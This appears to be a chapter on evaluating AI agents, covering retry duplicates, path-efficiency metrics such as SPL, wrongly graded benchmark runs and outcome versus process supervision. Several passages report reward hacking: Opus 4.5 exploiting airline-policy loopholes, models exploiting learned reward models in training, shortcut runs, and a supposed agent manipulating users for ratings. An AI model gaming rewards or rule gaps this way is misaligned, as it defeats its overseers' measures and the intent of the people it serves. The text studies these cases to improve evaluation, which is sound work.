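
Retrying is dangerous when a call that returned an error may still have worked, as with the payment to Alex. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on such cases, called lost acknowledgments, in 12 workflows that included payments, messages and database changes. Without a fault, the agents completed 84% of trials. When an acknowledgment was lost and the harness simply repeated failed calls, 53% of trials had a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

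The damage depended heavily on the tool. On five workflows where nothing blocked a repeated change, retrying produced a duplicate every time. On three others, the server could recognise a repeated request by a key attached to it, and using the key eliminated all the duplicates. In one migration, a database rule blocked a second attempt without needing a key. When the fault came before anything had changed, retries by otherwise competent agents caused no duplicates. The 53% applies to one retry rule with one set of tools, so an evaluator can't assume it holds for an agent that checks whether a payment went through before retrying.

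In 1,920 trials with six models, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated a failure as a problem 91% of the time when the tool returned an error, but only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Recovery rates based on rejected calls mainly cover the errors that agents notice most readily, so a good $r$ is no evidence that an agent would notice a wrong price.

How to read recovery therefore depends on what a mistaken call can do:

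| Setting | Success after an error | What to report beside the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching, reading, coding in a sandbox | A strength | $r$ and the number of runs behind it; steps lost to blind retries |
| Changes that the system checks first and can undo | Acceptable if the agent found the cause | $q$, $r$ and the first-error depth |
| Payments, messages, deletions | A warning, even when the final state is right | $q$, plus duplicate and reversed effects |
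| Changes whose confirmation can get lost | A strength only if the agent checked before retrying | Duplicate effects |

When an agent handles payments or deletions, a rejected call is a warning even if it did no harm, because the agent acted on something it hadn't verified and the tool happened to catch it. If the function-calling figures held for a shop with 1,000 jobs, the agent with the unchecked plan would make an invalid call in about 530 jobs and the agent with the checked plan in about 60, though each would succeed in 940. If one in fifty of the jobs with an invalid call also included a similar mistake that the tools accepted, about eleven customers would have a wrong charge or a deleted record with the unchecked plan, and about one with the checked plan. If the same jobs were searches through a product catalogue, the shop could ignore the difference and choose the cheaper agent.

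## Measuring how direct the agent's path was

An agent can make only valid calls, never backtrack, and still take forty steps on a job that needs ten. Robotics researchers faced this problem before language-model agents existed, because a robot that wanders through every room before it finds the kitchen wastes time and battery. Their standard measure is easy to compute when the evaluator knows the shortest route. For most software tasks nobody knows it, so the evaluator has to choose a reference path, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

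### Success weighted by path length

Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, set out a working group's recommendations for testing agents that have to find a place or an object in a building. The main one was to report *SPL*, success weighted by path length:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{l_i}{\max(p_i,\, l_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes (attempts), $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $l_i$ is the length of the shortest route to the goal around any walls, and $p_i$ is the distance the agent travelled. To succeed, the agent must stop close enough to the goal and signal that it has finished, so merely passing the goal doesn't count. Because the agent can stop just short of the goal, it may travel slightly less than $l_i$. The maximum in the denominator keeps its credit from exceeding 1 in that case.

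Take four episodes with a shortest path of 10 steps each. The agent succeeds in 10, 20 and 40 steps and fails once. The success rate is 0.75, and

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0}{4} \approx 0.44.$$

SPL is the success rate multiplied by the average directness of the successful runs, here 0.75 × 0.58, so very different agents can have the same score. Anderson and colleagues point out that an agent scores 0.5 if it always succeeds but takes a route twice the shortest length, or if it takes the shortest route but reaches the goal only half the time. For delivering medicines, a hospital would much prefer the agent that always succeeds.

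SPL also changes little when a long run gets much longer. Cutting the 20-step run to 10 steps would add 0.125 to the SPL of the four episodes, but lengthening the 40-step run to 400 would subtract only about 0.06. Anderson and colleagues recommend also publishing the distribution of $l_i/\max(p_i, l_i)$, which shows both problems. They expected an SPL of 0.5 to be a good score in reasonably complex, unfamiliar surroundings, and suggested measuring people's SPL on the same tasks to calibrate the measure.

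### Variants that repair SPL

A failed episode scores zero whether the agent stopped just short of the goal or never left the first room. *Soft SPL* replaces the success indicator with progress. With $d_0$ for the distance to the goal at the start and $d_1$ for the distance at the end, *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) gives it as

$$\text{soft SPL} = \left(1-\frac{d_1}{d_0}\right)\frac{d_0}{\max(d_0,\, p)}.$$

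If the failed run in the example ended 2 steps from the goal after 16 steps, it earns 0.8 × 0.625, or 0.5, and the average over the four episodes rises to 0.56. Soft SPL helps distinguish an agent that moves badly from one that moves well but misjudges where it is. However, it requires a meaningful distance to the goal, which many software tasks lack. For example, if an agent has looked up an order but not paid the refund, the customer has received none of the money.

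Tasks with several goals offer a more natural form of partial credit. In *MultiON* (2020), an agent has to find objects in a set order. Its score is the share of objects found, multiplied by the length of the shortest route to those objects divided by the length of the route it took. If the shortest route to three objects takes 10 steps per object, an agent that finds two of them in 40 steps scores 2/3 × 20/40, or 0.33. The survey *Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation* (2025) gives a formula with the same name that uses the shortest route to the final goal instead. Under that formula, the same run scores 2/3 × 30/40, or 0.5, so two such scores are comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula.

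Distance isn't always the right thing to measure either. A robot that stops at every corner to turn on the spot may travel the shortest path and still take twice as long as necessary. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) therefore compares times instead of distances and accounts for how the robot can move. Another variant in the survey counts actions.

ALFRED, a benchmark of household chores in a simulator, also counts actions, but takes the reference length from an expert demonstration. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the demonstration gets half credit. This makes the idea usable for software, because the reference can be any known way of doing the task, even if it isn't the shortest.

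### Choosing a reference length

Suppose a web agent completes a task in 24 steps. Its directness depends on what the evaluator compares it with (the lengths are invented):

| Reference | Length | Agent's ratio | SPL-style credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An oracle that knows where everything is | 6 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| The fewest steps a careful annotator can find | 8 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| The best run recorded so far | 10 | 2.4 | 0.42 |
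| An ordinary person's first attempt | 16 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

An *oracle* is a program with the whole map. In a maze, a floor plan or a network of links, it gives an exact and repeatable minimum path length. Unlike the oracle, the agent has to search for its route, so part of its extra path length comes from not knowing the way, and no amount of skill could remove that part. Prior knowledge of the environment therefore matters too, and Anderson and colleagues want evaluators to state how much of it an agent explored before the test.

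Human runs include some of that searching, though a single person's run may be unusually good or bad. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, uses several people. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), exactly ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the benchmark ranks those who finished by their number of actions and takes the upper-median player, who is third if four or five people finished. An agent that completes the level in $a$ actions against the human's $h$ then scores

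$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

as *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for such games, sets it out. An unfinished level scores zero. Because of the square, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 0.25 rather than the 0.5 that SPL would give. It can also earn up to 15% extra for beating the human, though a cap on the whole game means that this bonus can only make up for slower levels. An ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore neither a success rate nor comparable with an SPL.

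For WebArena, evaluators can use the 794 human-labelled trajectories that Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) collected in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*. Where no human runs exist, the shortest passing run by any agent is an easy substitute, but old scores change whenever an agent finds a shorter route. If the reference drops from 10 steps to 6, an agent's credit for the same 24 steps falls from 0.42 to 0.25. Evaluators should therefore freeze the reference and give it a version number. Someone should also read the run before it becomes the reference, because the agent may have passed by copying the answer.

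### How direct software agents have been

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six web agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. For each task an agent completed, they divided the number of steps it took by the number a human annotator needed. The agent's efficiency score is the average of these ratios, so lower is better. OpenAI's Operator scored 2.6, while the other agents scored about 1.0. Operator also had the highest success rate, at 61%, compared with 56% for Claude Computer Use 3.7 and about 30% for the other four.

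Xue and colleagues attribute the ratio to exploration. Operator searched websites widely and took up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks, while the other agents committed to one route and often got stuck. A combined score would have hidden how useful this exploration was. If every successful Operator run had been 2.6 times the reference length, Operator's SPL would have been 0.61 / 2.6, or about 0.23. An agent that solved 30% of the tasks at human length would have scored 0.30 and ranked higher. Exploration doesn't have to lengthen the path so much, though, because Claude Computer Use 3.7 came within five points of Operator's success rate at roughly the human length.

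*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) uses a stricter reference. For each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, it lists the fewest steps that a person judged necessary. It also groups actions that a person could take from the same screenshot, such as filling in several fields of a form, because an agent could plan those together. This grouping can change the result considerably. If a task needs eight actions in three groups, an agent that takes 12 steps has taken 1.5 times the number of actions but four times the number of groups.

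Judged this way, the leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. The best of the 16 agents succeeded on 41.4% of tasks but scored only 15.6% on a measure that discounts successes for extra steps and penalises failures separately. These results are from an earlier generation of agents. By September 2026, frontier models had succeeded on 79% to 86% of tasks in a revised version of OSWorld, above the human reference of 72%, according to *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026). Those success rates don't show whether the newer agents take a more direct path.

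In Hickey, Knight and Bishop's *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (October 2026), models and people tried to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking only on links. A program with the full network of links can compute the shortest route, but the players saw only the links on the current page. The most successful models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, reached the target about as often as people did, but in the games they won, they visited more articles on average than people did.

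Judging by the lengths of their runs, the language models and the humans seem to have played differently. The models' extra steps fitted a geometric distribution, which results when each further step has the same chance of ending the game, however long it has lasted. One would expect this from a player who isn't closing in on the target. The human games didn't fit a geometric distribution.

But the comparison has several weaknesses. Nine people played 109 games and reported their own results. They had ten minutes per game, while the models had 100 steps. A person heading for a 60-click win may have run out of time, and that game would count as a failure and drop out of the average, whereas a model's 60-step win stayed in. Hickey and colleagues accept that the time limit probably contributed to the gap, and note that another study, *LLM-WikiRace*, found otherwise on an easier set of games.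 The models Hickey and colleagues tested were old by the time their study appeared, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

### Averages over successes favour agents that solve easy tasks

An agent can improve its average by failing the tasks that take it longest. In the four episodes at the start, the successful runs took 1, 2 and 4 times the shortest path, an average of 2.33. If the evaluator stops every run after 25 steps, the 40-step success becomes a failure and the average falls to 1.5. The agent now looks more direct, although it works the same way and completes fewer tasks. SPL avoids this error, since it falls from 0.44 to 0.38.

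*Navigating Motion Agents in Dynamic and Cluttered Environments through LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on plotting routes across real floor plans, using A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the shortest routes. The baseline did no planning and moved in a straight line from start to goal. It succeeded only when nothing was in the way, which was 37% of cases, and its route was then always the shortest. Llama-3.3-70B, given the floor plan as code, succeeded in 39.7% of cases, but its SPL (success weighted by path length) was 0.316, compared with 0.370 for the baseline. Even SPL can therefore rank an agent that attempts difficult routes below one that can't complete them.

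Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe the bias in *M-Plan*, noting that a method with a lower success rate may use fewer steps per success because it solves only the easier tasks. Their results with the model Qwen3-32B on a set of planning puzzles illustrate it. HiPlan is an earlier method, and M-Plan is their own. The last row follows from their published figures.

| | HiPlan | M-Plan |
|---|---|---|
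| Success rate | 22.2% | 52.8% |
| Steps per successful run | 13.5 | 15.4 |
| Steps per run, including failures | 26.3 | 22.3 |
| Steps per successful run, divided by success rate | 60.7 | 29.2 |
| All steps, divided by number of successes | 119 | 42 |

HiPlan's runs are shorter on average than M-Plan's if only successes count, and somewhat longer if failures are included. In the last two rows, HiPlan needs over twice as many steps as M-Plan. Liu and colleagues prefer the fourth row, *Meta-Step*, which treats each failed run as if it had been as long as a successful one. The averages imply that failed runs lasted about 30 steps with both methods, so Meta-Step understates the number of steps taken in failed runs. The last row counts every step the agent took, like cost per success but with steps in place of dollars.

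Neither row shows whether one method is more direct on the same puzzle. To find out, an evaluator has to compare the agents on the tasks that both solved. Suppose agent A solves 50 easy tasks at the reference length and fails 50 hard ones. Agent B solves the easy tasks equally well and also solves the hard ones at twice the reference length. A's average ratio is 1.0 and B's is 1.5, but on the shared tasks both average 1.0. Dividing by a reference length alone doesn't correct for difficulty, because agents tend to take more unnecessary steps on hard tasks. The shared tasks are mostly easy, so the evaluator should also publish how many there were.

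### Checking work adds steps

Reading a record back after changing it makes the path longer, often without affecting the final state. Suppose a job takes at least 10 steps and an agent that never checks its work succeeds 90% of the time, always by the shortest path. Its SPL is 0.90. A second agent adds two steps to check the result, which raises its success rate to 95%. It fails half as often, but its SPL is only 0.95 × 10/12, or 0.79. Even if checking removed every failure, SPL would reach only 0.83, so a developer who tuned the agent to maximise SPL would remove the checks.

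Xue and colleagues note that Operator routinely rechecked the task's requirements and corrected its search filters, which they count as one of its strengths. Operator's ratio of 2.6 doesn't separate those steps from exploration or aimless clicking.

To deal with this, an evaluator can add the checks a careful worker would make to the reference, so that they don't count as extra steps. The evaluator can also count reads, writes and messages separately, using the division from Cao and colleagues. An agent that pays a refund with six reads and one write is being cautious, but the evaluator has reason to read the transcript if the agent made six writes and only one read.

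### Steps, tokens, time and money

A step is whatever the harness counts as one action, and steps can differ enormously in how long they take and what they cost. Aggarwal and colleagues built their benchmark to measure time and cost on identical virtual machines. One of their comparisons changed only how much Gemini 3 Flash Preview reasoned before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Score | Steps per task | Tokens generated per task | Time per task |
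|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.6% | 56.0 | 1,598 | 492 seconds |
| Medium | 57.6% | 32.5 | 4,125 | 268 seconds |

Low effort looks more than twice as efficient if you count tokens generated, but it is much worse in steps and time. With little reasoning, the model repeated actions that didn't work, such as trying to type text into a spreadsheet through key combinations. But more reasoning isn't always faster. On the same tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at both low and medium effort, but took 127 seconds at low and 250 at medium.

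Two runs with similar step counts can also take very different amounts of time. Abhyankar and colleagues describe one task that two agents completed in 50 and 54 steps. The first took over 40 minutes. The second took almost twice as long because it drafted several candidate actions at every step and used another model call to choose among them. Many agents also send the model the history of all previous steps each time, which makes later steps slower, and a step near the end of a run can take three times as long as one at the start. A run with twice as many steps may therefore take well over twice as long.

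The ranking changes again when agents are compared by price. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort matched GPT-6 Astra's best OSWorld score in almost the same time, but cost $0.11 per task compared with $0.71.

Time is also the hardest of these quantities to compare between laboratories, because it depends on the machines as well as the agent. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from 2–3 seconds to a few milliseconds, tasks could take longer overall because the screenshot sometimes arrived before the application had responded. In one run, the agent opened a "Save As" window, didn't see it in the first screenshot and requested a second screenshot 5.8 seconds later.

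### Paths shorter than the reference

A very short path may be a shortcut that the task was supposed to rule out. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that only typed a query into Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of tasks from WebVoyager, an older web benchmark, and 22% of the tasks in their own benchmark. In their main test, they told the agents not to use Google Search.

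SPL gives such a run full credit, and a score like ARC-AGI-3's would give it a bonus. Skipping a required identity check also shortens the path. An evaluator should therefore calculate directness only for passing runs that broke no rules, and read the runs that are much shorter than the reference. Some will be clever solutions, in which case the reference needs updating.

### Which measure to report

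The best measure depends on who will use the number and what an extra step costs them.

| Purpose | What to report |
|---|---|
| Ranking agents where the shortest path is known | SPL, with the success rate beside it |
| Finding out which of two agents is more direct | The ratio of their steps on tasks that both solved, and the number of those tasks |
| Comparing agents with people | The ratio to several people's runs, with the same limits for both |
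| Setting a budget | The cost per success |
| Deciding whether users will wait | The median and the slowest tenth of task times, on stated hardware |
| Finding out why runs fail | Progress towards the goal, and the length of failed runs |
| Payments, deletions and other risky changes | The number of writes beyond those needed, with reads left out |

An evaluator can calculate most of these measures afterwards by saving five things for every attempt: the number of steps by type, the tokens, the time, the price and whether it passed. An evaluator who saves only the averages cannot make the comparison on shared tasks. For an agent that works overnight on a fixed budget, the number of steps hardly matters, and a developer who shortens its path but lowers its success rate has made it worse.

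## Finding sound work that was marked as failed

Nearly every measure described so far gives a failed run zero, even if the work was sound until the last step or the grader was wrong to reject it. An evaluator who reads the failures can sort them into four kinds:

| Kind of failed run | Example | Grading error? |
|---|---|---|
| Sound work with a real slip at the end | The refund agent follows every rule but mistypes the card number | No |
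| Valid work that the task's author didn't foresee | The agent saves a script in a sensible folder, but the tests look in another that the task never named | Yes |
| A fault in the environment or harness | A search tool cannot return the records that the task depends on | Yes, though the agent might have failed anyway |
| A failure from the start | The agent misreads the request and works on the wrong order | No |

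Such grading errors are fairly common. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failing verdicts from five benchmarks and found 15.3% of them wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the verdicts, the grader had rejected acceptable work, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. WebArena's errors were mostly rejections of acceptable work, because its answer matching was too strict. AssistantBench's errors came from broken tasks, because its tasks run on the open web, where agents met dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls.

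A grader can also wrongly fail some runs without wrongly passing any. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two annotators looked for wrongly failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. One found 37 and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. A manual check of every passing run found no false passes, so the pass rate on that benchmark understated how often this agent succeeded.

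### When the grader rejects valid work

The simplest cases involve a detail that the grader requires but the task never mentions. Anthropic gives the example of Terminal-Bench tasks that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, even though the tests only worked with a particular path. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5's score there rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed such problems and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold. Because the new score reflects both changes, these figures don't show how much of the rise was due to grading.

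In several of METR's time-horizon tasks, the instructions told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. As a result, an agent that followed the instructions and stopped at the stated score failed, while one that ignored the target could pass.

Deciding what counts as valid is harder when the dispute is about a policy. In τ²-bench's airline tasks, the policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, but it lets any passenger change cabin and lets passengers in other cabins change flights. Opus 4.5 found that a customer could upgrade first and then change flights, and that it could also cancel a ticket and make a new booking. The expected outcome was a refusal, so the grader marked these runs as failed.

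In its guide for engineers, Anthropic says that the model failed the test as written but found a better solution for the user. In the system card for Opus 4.5, it describes the same behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. Whether the run was sound work depends on what the airline wanted the rule to prevent, which the policy does not make clear. When Anthropic added wording that ruled out every path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes, which suggests it had been following its reading of the rule rather than disregarding it.

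*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) classes a failed run as a loophole case if the agent relied on a particular clause, the clause is ambiguous or silent on the point, and a competent human employee could defend the same decision. Such cases need a clearer policy or a grader that accepts more than one outcome. If the expected action breaks the policy under every reading, the answer key is wrong and needs correcting.

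By this test, Cao found that loopholes affected seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 retail tasks, where the tools block the ambiguous sequences. On one of the seven, three models ran the task four times each, and all 12 runs failed. The policy allows a compensation certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Agents took this to mean that a customer who changes nothing gets no certificate, but the answer key required them to send one.

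GPT-5 passed 9 of its 28 runs on the seven tasks. Dropping those tasks raises its score from 60.0% to 64.5%, while the other two models gain less than a point each. Cao argues that ambiguity must be the cause, because merely difficult tasks should hurt the strongest model least. With only seven tasks, the evidence for this is suggestive at best. If all 19 of GPT-5's failures on the seven tasks were sound work, its score across all tasks would be 69.5%, but probably not all of them were. In three of its four runs on one task, GPT-5 booked a second reservation for the customer without cancelling the old one.

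### Three design flaws in one τ-bench task

The airline run in which the simulated customer left before GPT-5 could make an approved booking exposes more than an unlucky ending. The customer had asked to cancel a basic economy ticket, then to change its date, then to add insurance. GPT-5 rightly refused all three and offered a separate new booking for 186 dollars, which the policy allows. Cao and colleagues trace three flaws in the benchmark through this case:

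- A missing alternative. The task's author assumed that an agent would either refuse or break the rules, and didn't consider that it might refuse and then sell the customer another ticket.
- Contradictory checks. Two written assertions say that the agent should not cancel or change the old reservation, and a new booking satisfies both. The database comparison, however, fails an agent for any change at all.
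- An early ending. Because the customer left before the booking, the database stayed unchanged and the run passed.

With one more turn, GPT-5 would have made a legitimate booking and failed. On the same task, Mistral-Large-3 agreed to a cancellation with a 100-dollar certificate, which the policy forbids, but it passed because the conversation ended before it could act. In other tasks, an early ending can make an agent fail by stopping it before its last required action. Anthropic added an instruction to the simulated user in its telecom tests to prevent incorrect endings.

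The number of the 50 airline tasks judged to be flawed depends on the reviewer and the definition of a flaw. Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out 24 tasks, for reasons including wrong passenger details, answer keys that require forbidden cancellations, and requests about dates already past. Cao's count of seven includes only loopholes. The τ³-bench release changed 29 tasks, and Sierra says many of the release's revisions came from outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and from contributors including Anthropic.

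Cao points out that those revisions left the airline policy unchanged. One revised task now permits the upgrade-then-change route and another does not, although the same clause governs both. Anyone who writes a new task about that clause will have to guess which answer the maintainers want. The maintainers could settle the question for every task by adding one sentence to the policy.

Before the τ³-bench release, Anthropic had made its own corrected version of the airline tasks, which fixed loopholes and other faults:

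| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are tied on the original tasks, but on the corrected ones Opus 4.5 leads by ten points and Sonnet 4.5 no longer has its seven-point lead over Opus 4.1. Anthropic made these corrections while testing its own models, and a developer has a strong incentive to look hardest at the tasks its newest model fails. However, Anthropic submitted the fixes to the benchmark's maintainers, so others could check them.

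### Faults in the environment

*WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which updates a benchmark of office tasks, lists several faults that no agent could have overcome. The prompts for ten email tasks displayed line breaks as a backslash and an "n", while the answer key contained real line breaks. An agent that copied the text exactly failed all ten. Other tasks required the agent to assign work to whoever had the fewest tasks, but the search tool returned at most five results, and no other tool listed everyone's tasks.

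The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that bugs like these can make an agent look less capable than it is, but gives no figure for the effect. In 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks, it found other failures that are weak evidence about skill. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%.

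Evaluators should count refusals separately from other failures. Marking a refusal as failed is correct, since the agent didn't do the task. But someone who wants to know what the model could do if its safeguards failed can't treat a refusal as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### A real slip near the end

One wrong action can ruin an otherwise sound run, particularly if it changes data. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the earliest action that took a run off a successful course and into failure. On τ-bench, each additional wrong action that changed the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of success has odds of 4 to 1. A 92% cut lowers them to 0.32 to 1, or a 24% chance.

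An error that appears late can still be serious. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for finding the critical error in a long run, describes an airline agent that went wrong at step 25 by offering to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class, although the policy requires the same cabin on every flight in a reservation. An agent that hasn't learned this rule will make the mistake whenever the question comes up, whereas one that mistypes a card number can probably copy numbers correctly.

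An evaluator can tell the two apart by restoring the environment to just before the error and rerunning the agent from there several times. If it usually succeeds, the error was a slip.

### Milestones and partial credit

Partial credit records how far a failed run got. The task's author lists *milestones*, intermediate conditions that a program or a reviewer can check, such as finding the right order. If a task has $M$ milestones, and $m_j$ is 1 when the agent reaches milestone $j$ and 0 otherwise, then

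$$\text{progress} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\, m_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j = 1.$$

With equal weights $w_j$, progress is simply the share of milestones reached.

Benchmarks score partial progress differently. AgentBoard reports a progress rate between 0 and 1, which Cao and colleagues describe as capturing partial advancement. ToolSandbox combines milestones with "minefields", events that must not happen, and scores a run zero if any minefield occurs. TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company, awards half of the score for checkpoints and the other half only for finishing the whole task.

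Suppose three agents each make 100 attempts at tasks with ten equal milestones:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Milestones reached in each failed run | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average progress | 92% | 36% | 60% |
| Half for progress, half for finishing | 56% | 28% | 55% |

A's average progress is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 90%, or 92%. A and B have the same pass rate, but their developers have very different work to do. If A always fails at the same last step, one repair could raise its pass rate greatly, whereas B usually goes wrong near the beginning.

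Average progress also puts A far ahead of C, even though C finishes two and a half times as many tasks. When finishing counts for half the score, A still leads by a point. An agent that reached nine of the ten milestones on every task but never finished one would have 90% progress. With finishing counted as half, it would score 45%, well above B.

The result also depends on how the author divides the task. If the first nine milestones are easy lookups and the author merges them into one, A's average progress drops from 92% to 60% with no change in its behaviour. An agent that takes a valid but unforeseen route may also miss several milestones, so milestone scores can repeat the grader's mistakes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) avoids a weighted total by giving separate marks for correct tool calls, task completion and the verified outcome.

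An agent should get no partial credit in any score used to claim that it completes tasks at a certain rate, succeeds every time or can work unsupervised. A customer who needed a refund gets nothing from nine correct steps if the refund never arrives. Unfinished work can even leave a customer worse off than if the agent had done nothing, for example if it cancels her old ticket and then fails to book the new one.

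The argument against partial credit is much weaker when a developer is deciding what to fix, or when every agent fails a benchmark and the pass rate can't show which came closer. Anthropic argues for partial credit using the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't process the refund. Those steps have real value if a human colleague can rely on them and take over from there. Partial progress also matters in tests of dangerous abilities, since an attacker might supply the step the agent couldn't complete.

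### Reviewing the failures

Evaluators can find most wrongly failed runs without reading every transcript:

1. Run the reference solutions. For *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatically generated graders, the researchers did this on 66 Terminal-Bench tasks. In their environment, the reference solution failed its own tests on 22 tasks and produced no verdict on ten more. Another task's environment would not build. They left out all 33, since an agent's failure there would have shown nothing.
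2. Draw a random sample of failed runs, and separately read some from every task that no agent has passed. The random sample gives an estimate of the error rate. The unpassed tasks are a good place to look for broken ones, but including them in the estimate would inflate it.
3. Sort the runs by cause and write down the evidence. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) changes a failure to a success only if the run demonstrably met the task's requirements. Its reviewers give most weight to the state of the environment, then to screenshots, and least to the agent's own account. Screenshots matter a good deal. In the computer-use audit, taking them away reduced the wrongly failed runs that two model judges detected from 14 to 8 and from 10 to 6.
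4. Repair the tasks and repeat every attempt at them, including those that passed. Repeating only the failures would give the agent extra tries.
5. Publish the original score and the corrected one.

Reviewing only the failures can raise a score but never lower it, so the same evaluator should also audit the passes. Repairs can lower scores too. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, repaired invalid tasks and separately stopped the grader from accepting empty or malformed outputs. Strong models scored much higher on the repaired tasks, while the stricter grader substantially lowered small models' scores.

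Suppose an agent passes 300 of 500 attempts, and the evaluator reads 50 of the 200 failures. Five are valid work that the grader rejected, three are harness faults, 14 are late slips and 28 went wrong early. At that 10% rate of wrongly rejected work, about 20 of the 200 failures should have passed, which raises the score from 60% to about 64%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the corrected score runs from roughly 62% to 69%. Harness faults probably affected about 12 attempts. The agent would have to repeat those in a working environment before any could count as successes, and they could add at most another 2.4 points.

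## Arguments for and against scoring the process

An evaluator who keeps the trajectories can grade both them and the final state, but many choose not to, some for good reasons. The dispute began before agent benchmarks, when researchers working on language models that solve mathematics problems had to decide whether to reward a model for its answer or for its reasoning.

### Answers and reasoning in mathematics

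*Outcome supervision* trains a model with feedback on its final result, and *process supervision* with feedback on each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school word problems. One model learned from step-by-step solutions written by people, and another learned from those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. Their final-answer error rates were almost the same, at 22.3% and 23.5% respectively.

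Human raters then read solutions with correct final answers and found a wrong step in 11.4% of the first model's solutions and 19.8% of the second's. In one solution, the second model stated that there are two days in a day but still calculated the right number of face masks.

The difference is less certain than it looks. The second figure ranges from 7.9%, if both raters had to find a mistake, to 31.7%, if one was enough, and this overlaps with the range for the first model. The models also differed in more than their feedback, since only the first had trained on human-written solutions. But the gap remained when a *reward model*, a second model trained to score solutions, picked the best of 96 samples from each (4.4% for the first model and 12.4% for the second).

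*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) made a stronger case for process supervision on harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 individual steps as good, bad or neutral, and a reward model learned from the labels. When it chose among many solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked correctly on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. These two larger models had different training data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment with identical data.

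These scores count only final answers, and Lightman and colleagues did not then train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result therefore shows that step labels help to pick out correct answers, but it does not show what happens when a model learns to get high ratings from the reward model.

That problem helped lead developers back to outcome rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reasoning model trained using fixed rules that checked its answers and their format. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, both those that score outcomes and those that score steps, because the models being trained exploited them in large-scale training and retraining them took a lot of computing power. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the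 company had tried step-level rewards early on but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

DeepSeek still scored part of the process. The first version's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so the company added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

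### What carries over to agents

Uesato and colleagues found that two systems can be equally good at reaching the right result but differ in how they reach it, and DeepSeek found that a model in training exploits a learned judge. Both findings apply directly to agents.

Outcome rewards are likely to give agents less guidance about how to work than they give a model solving mathematics problems. A wrong step in a mathematics solution harms nobody, and because it usually spoils the answer, rewarding correct answers also discourages bad reasoning to some extent. Uesato and colleagues expect this to work less well elsewhere, because bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For example, an agent that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

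Steps are easier to define in an agent's work than in an argument. A tool call has a clear beginning and end, and the environment logs what it did. An evaluator can therefore check whether the agent confirmed an identity before making a payment.

The experiments in mathematics were also about training. An exploitable judge poses less risk when an evaluator only measures a finished agent, as long as developers don't tune agents to the judge's scores.

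### Risks that the final state doesn't show

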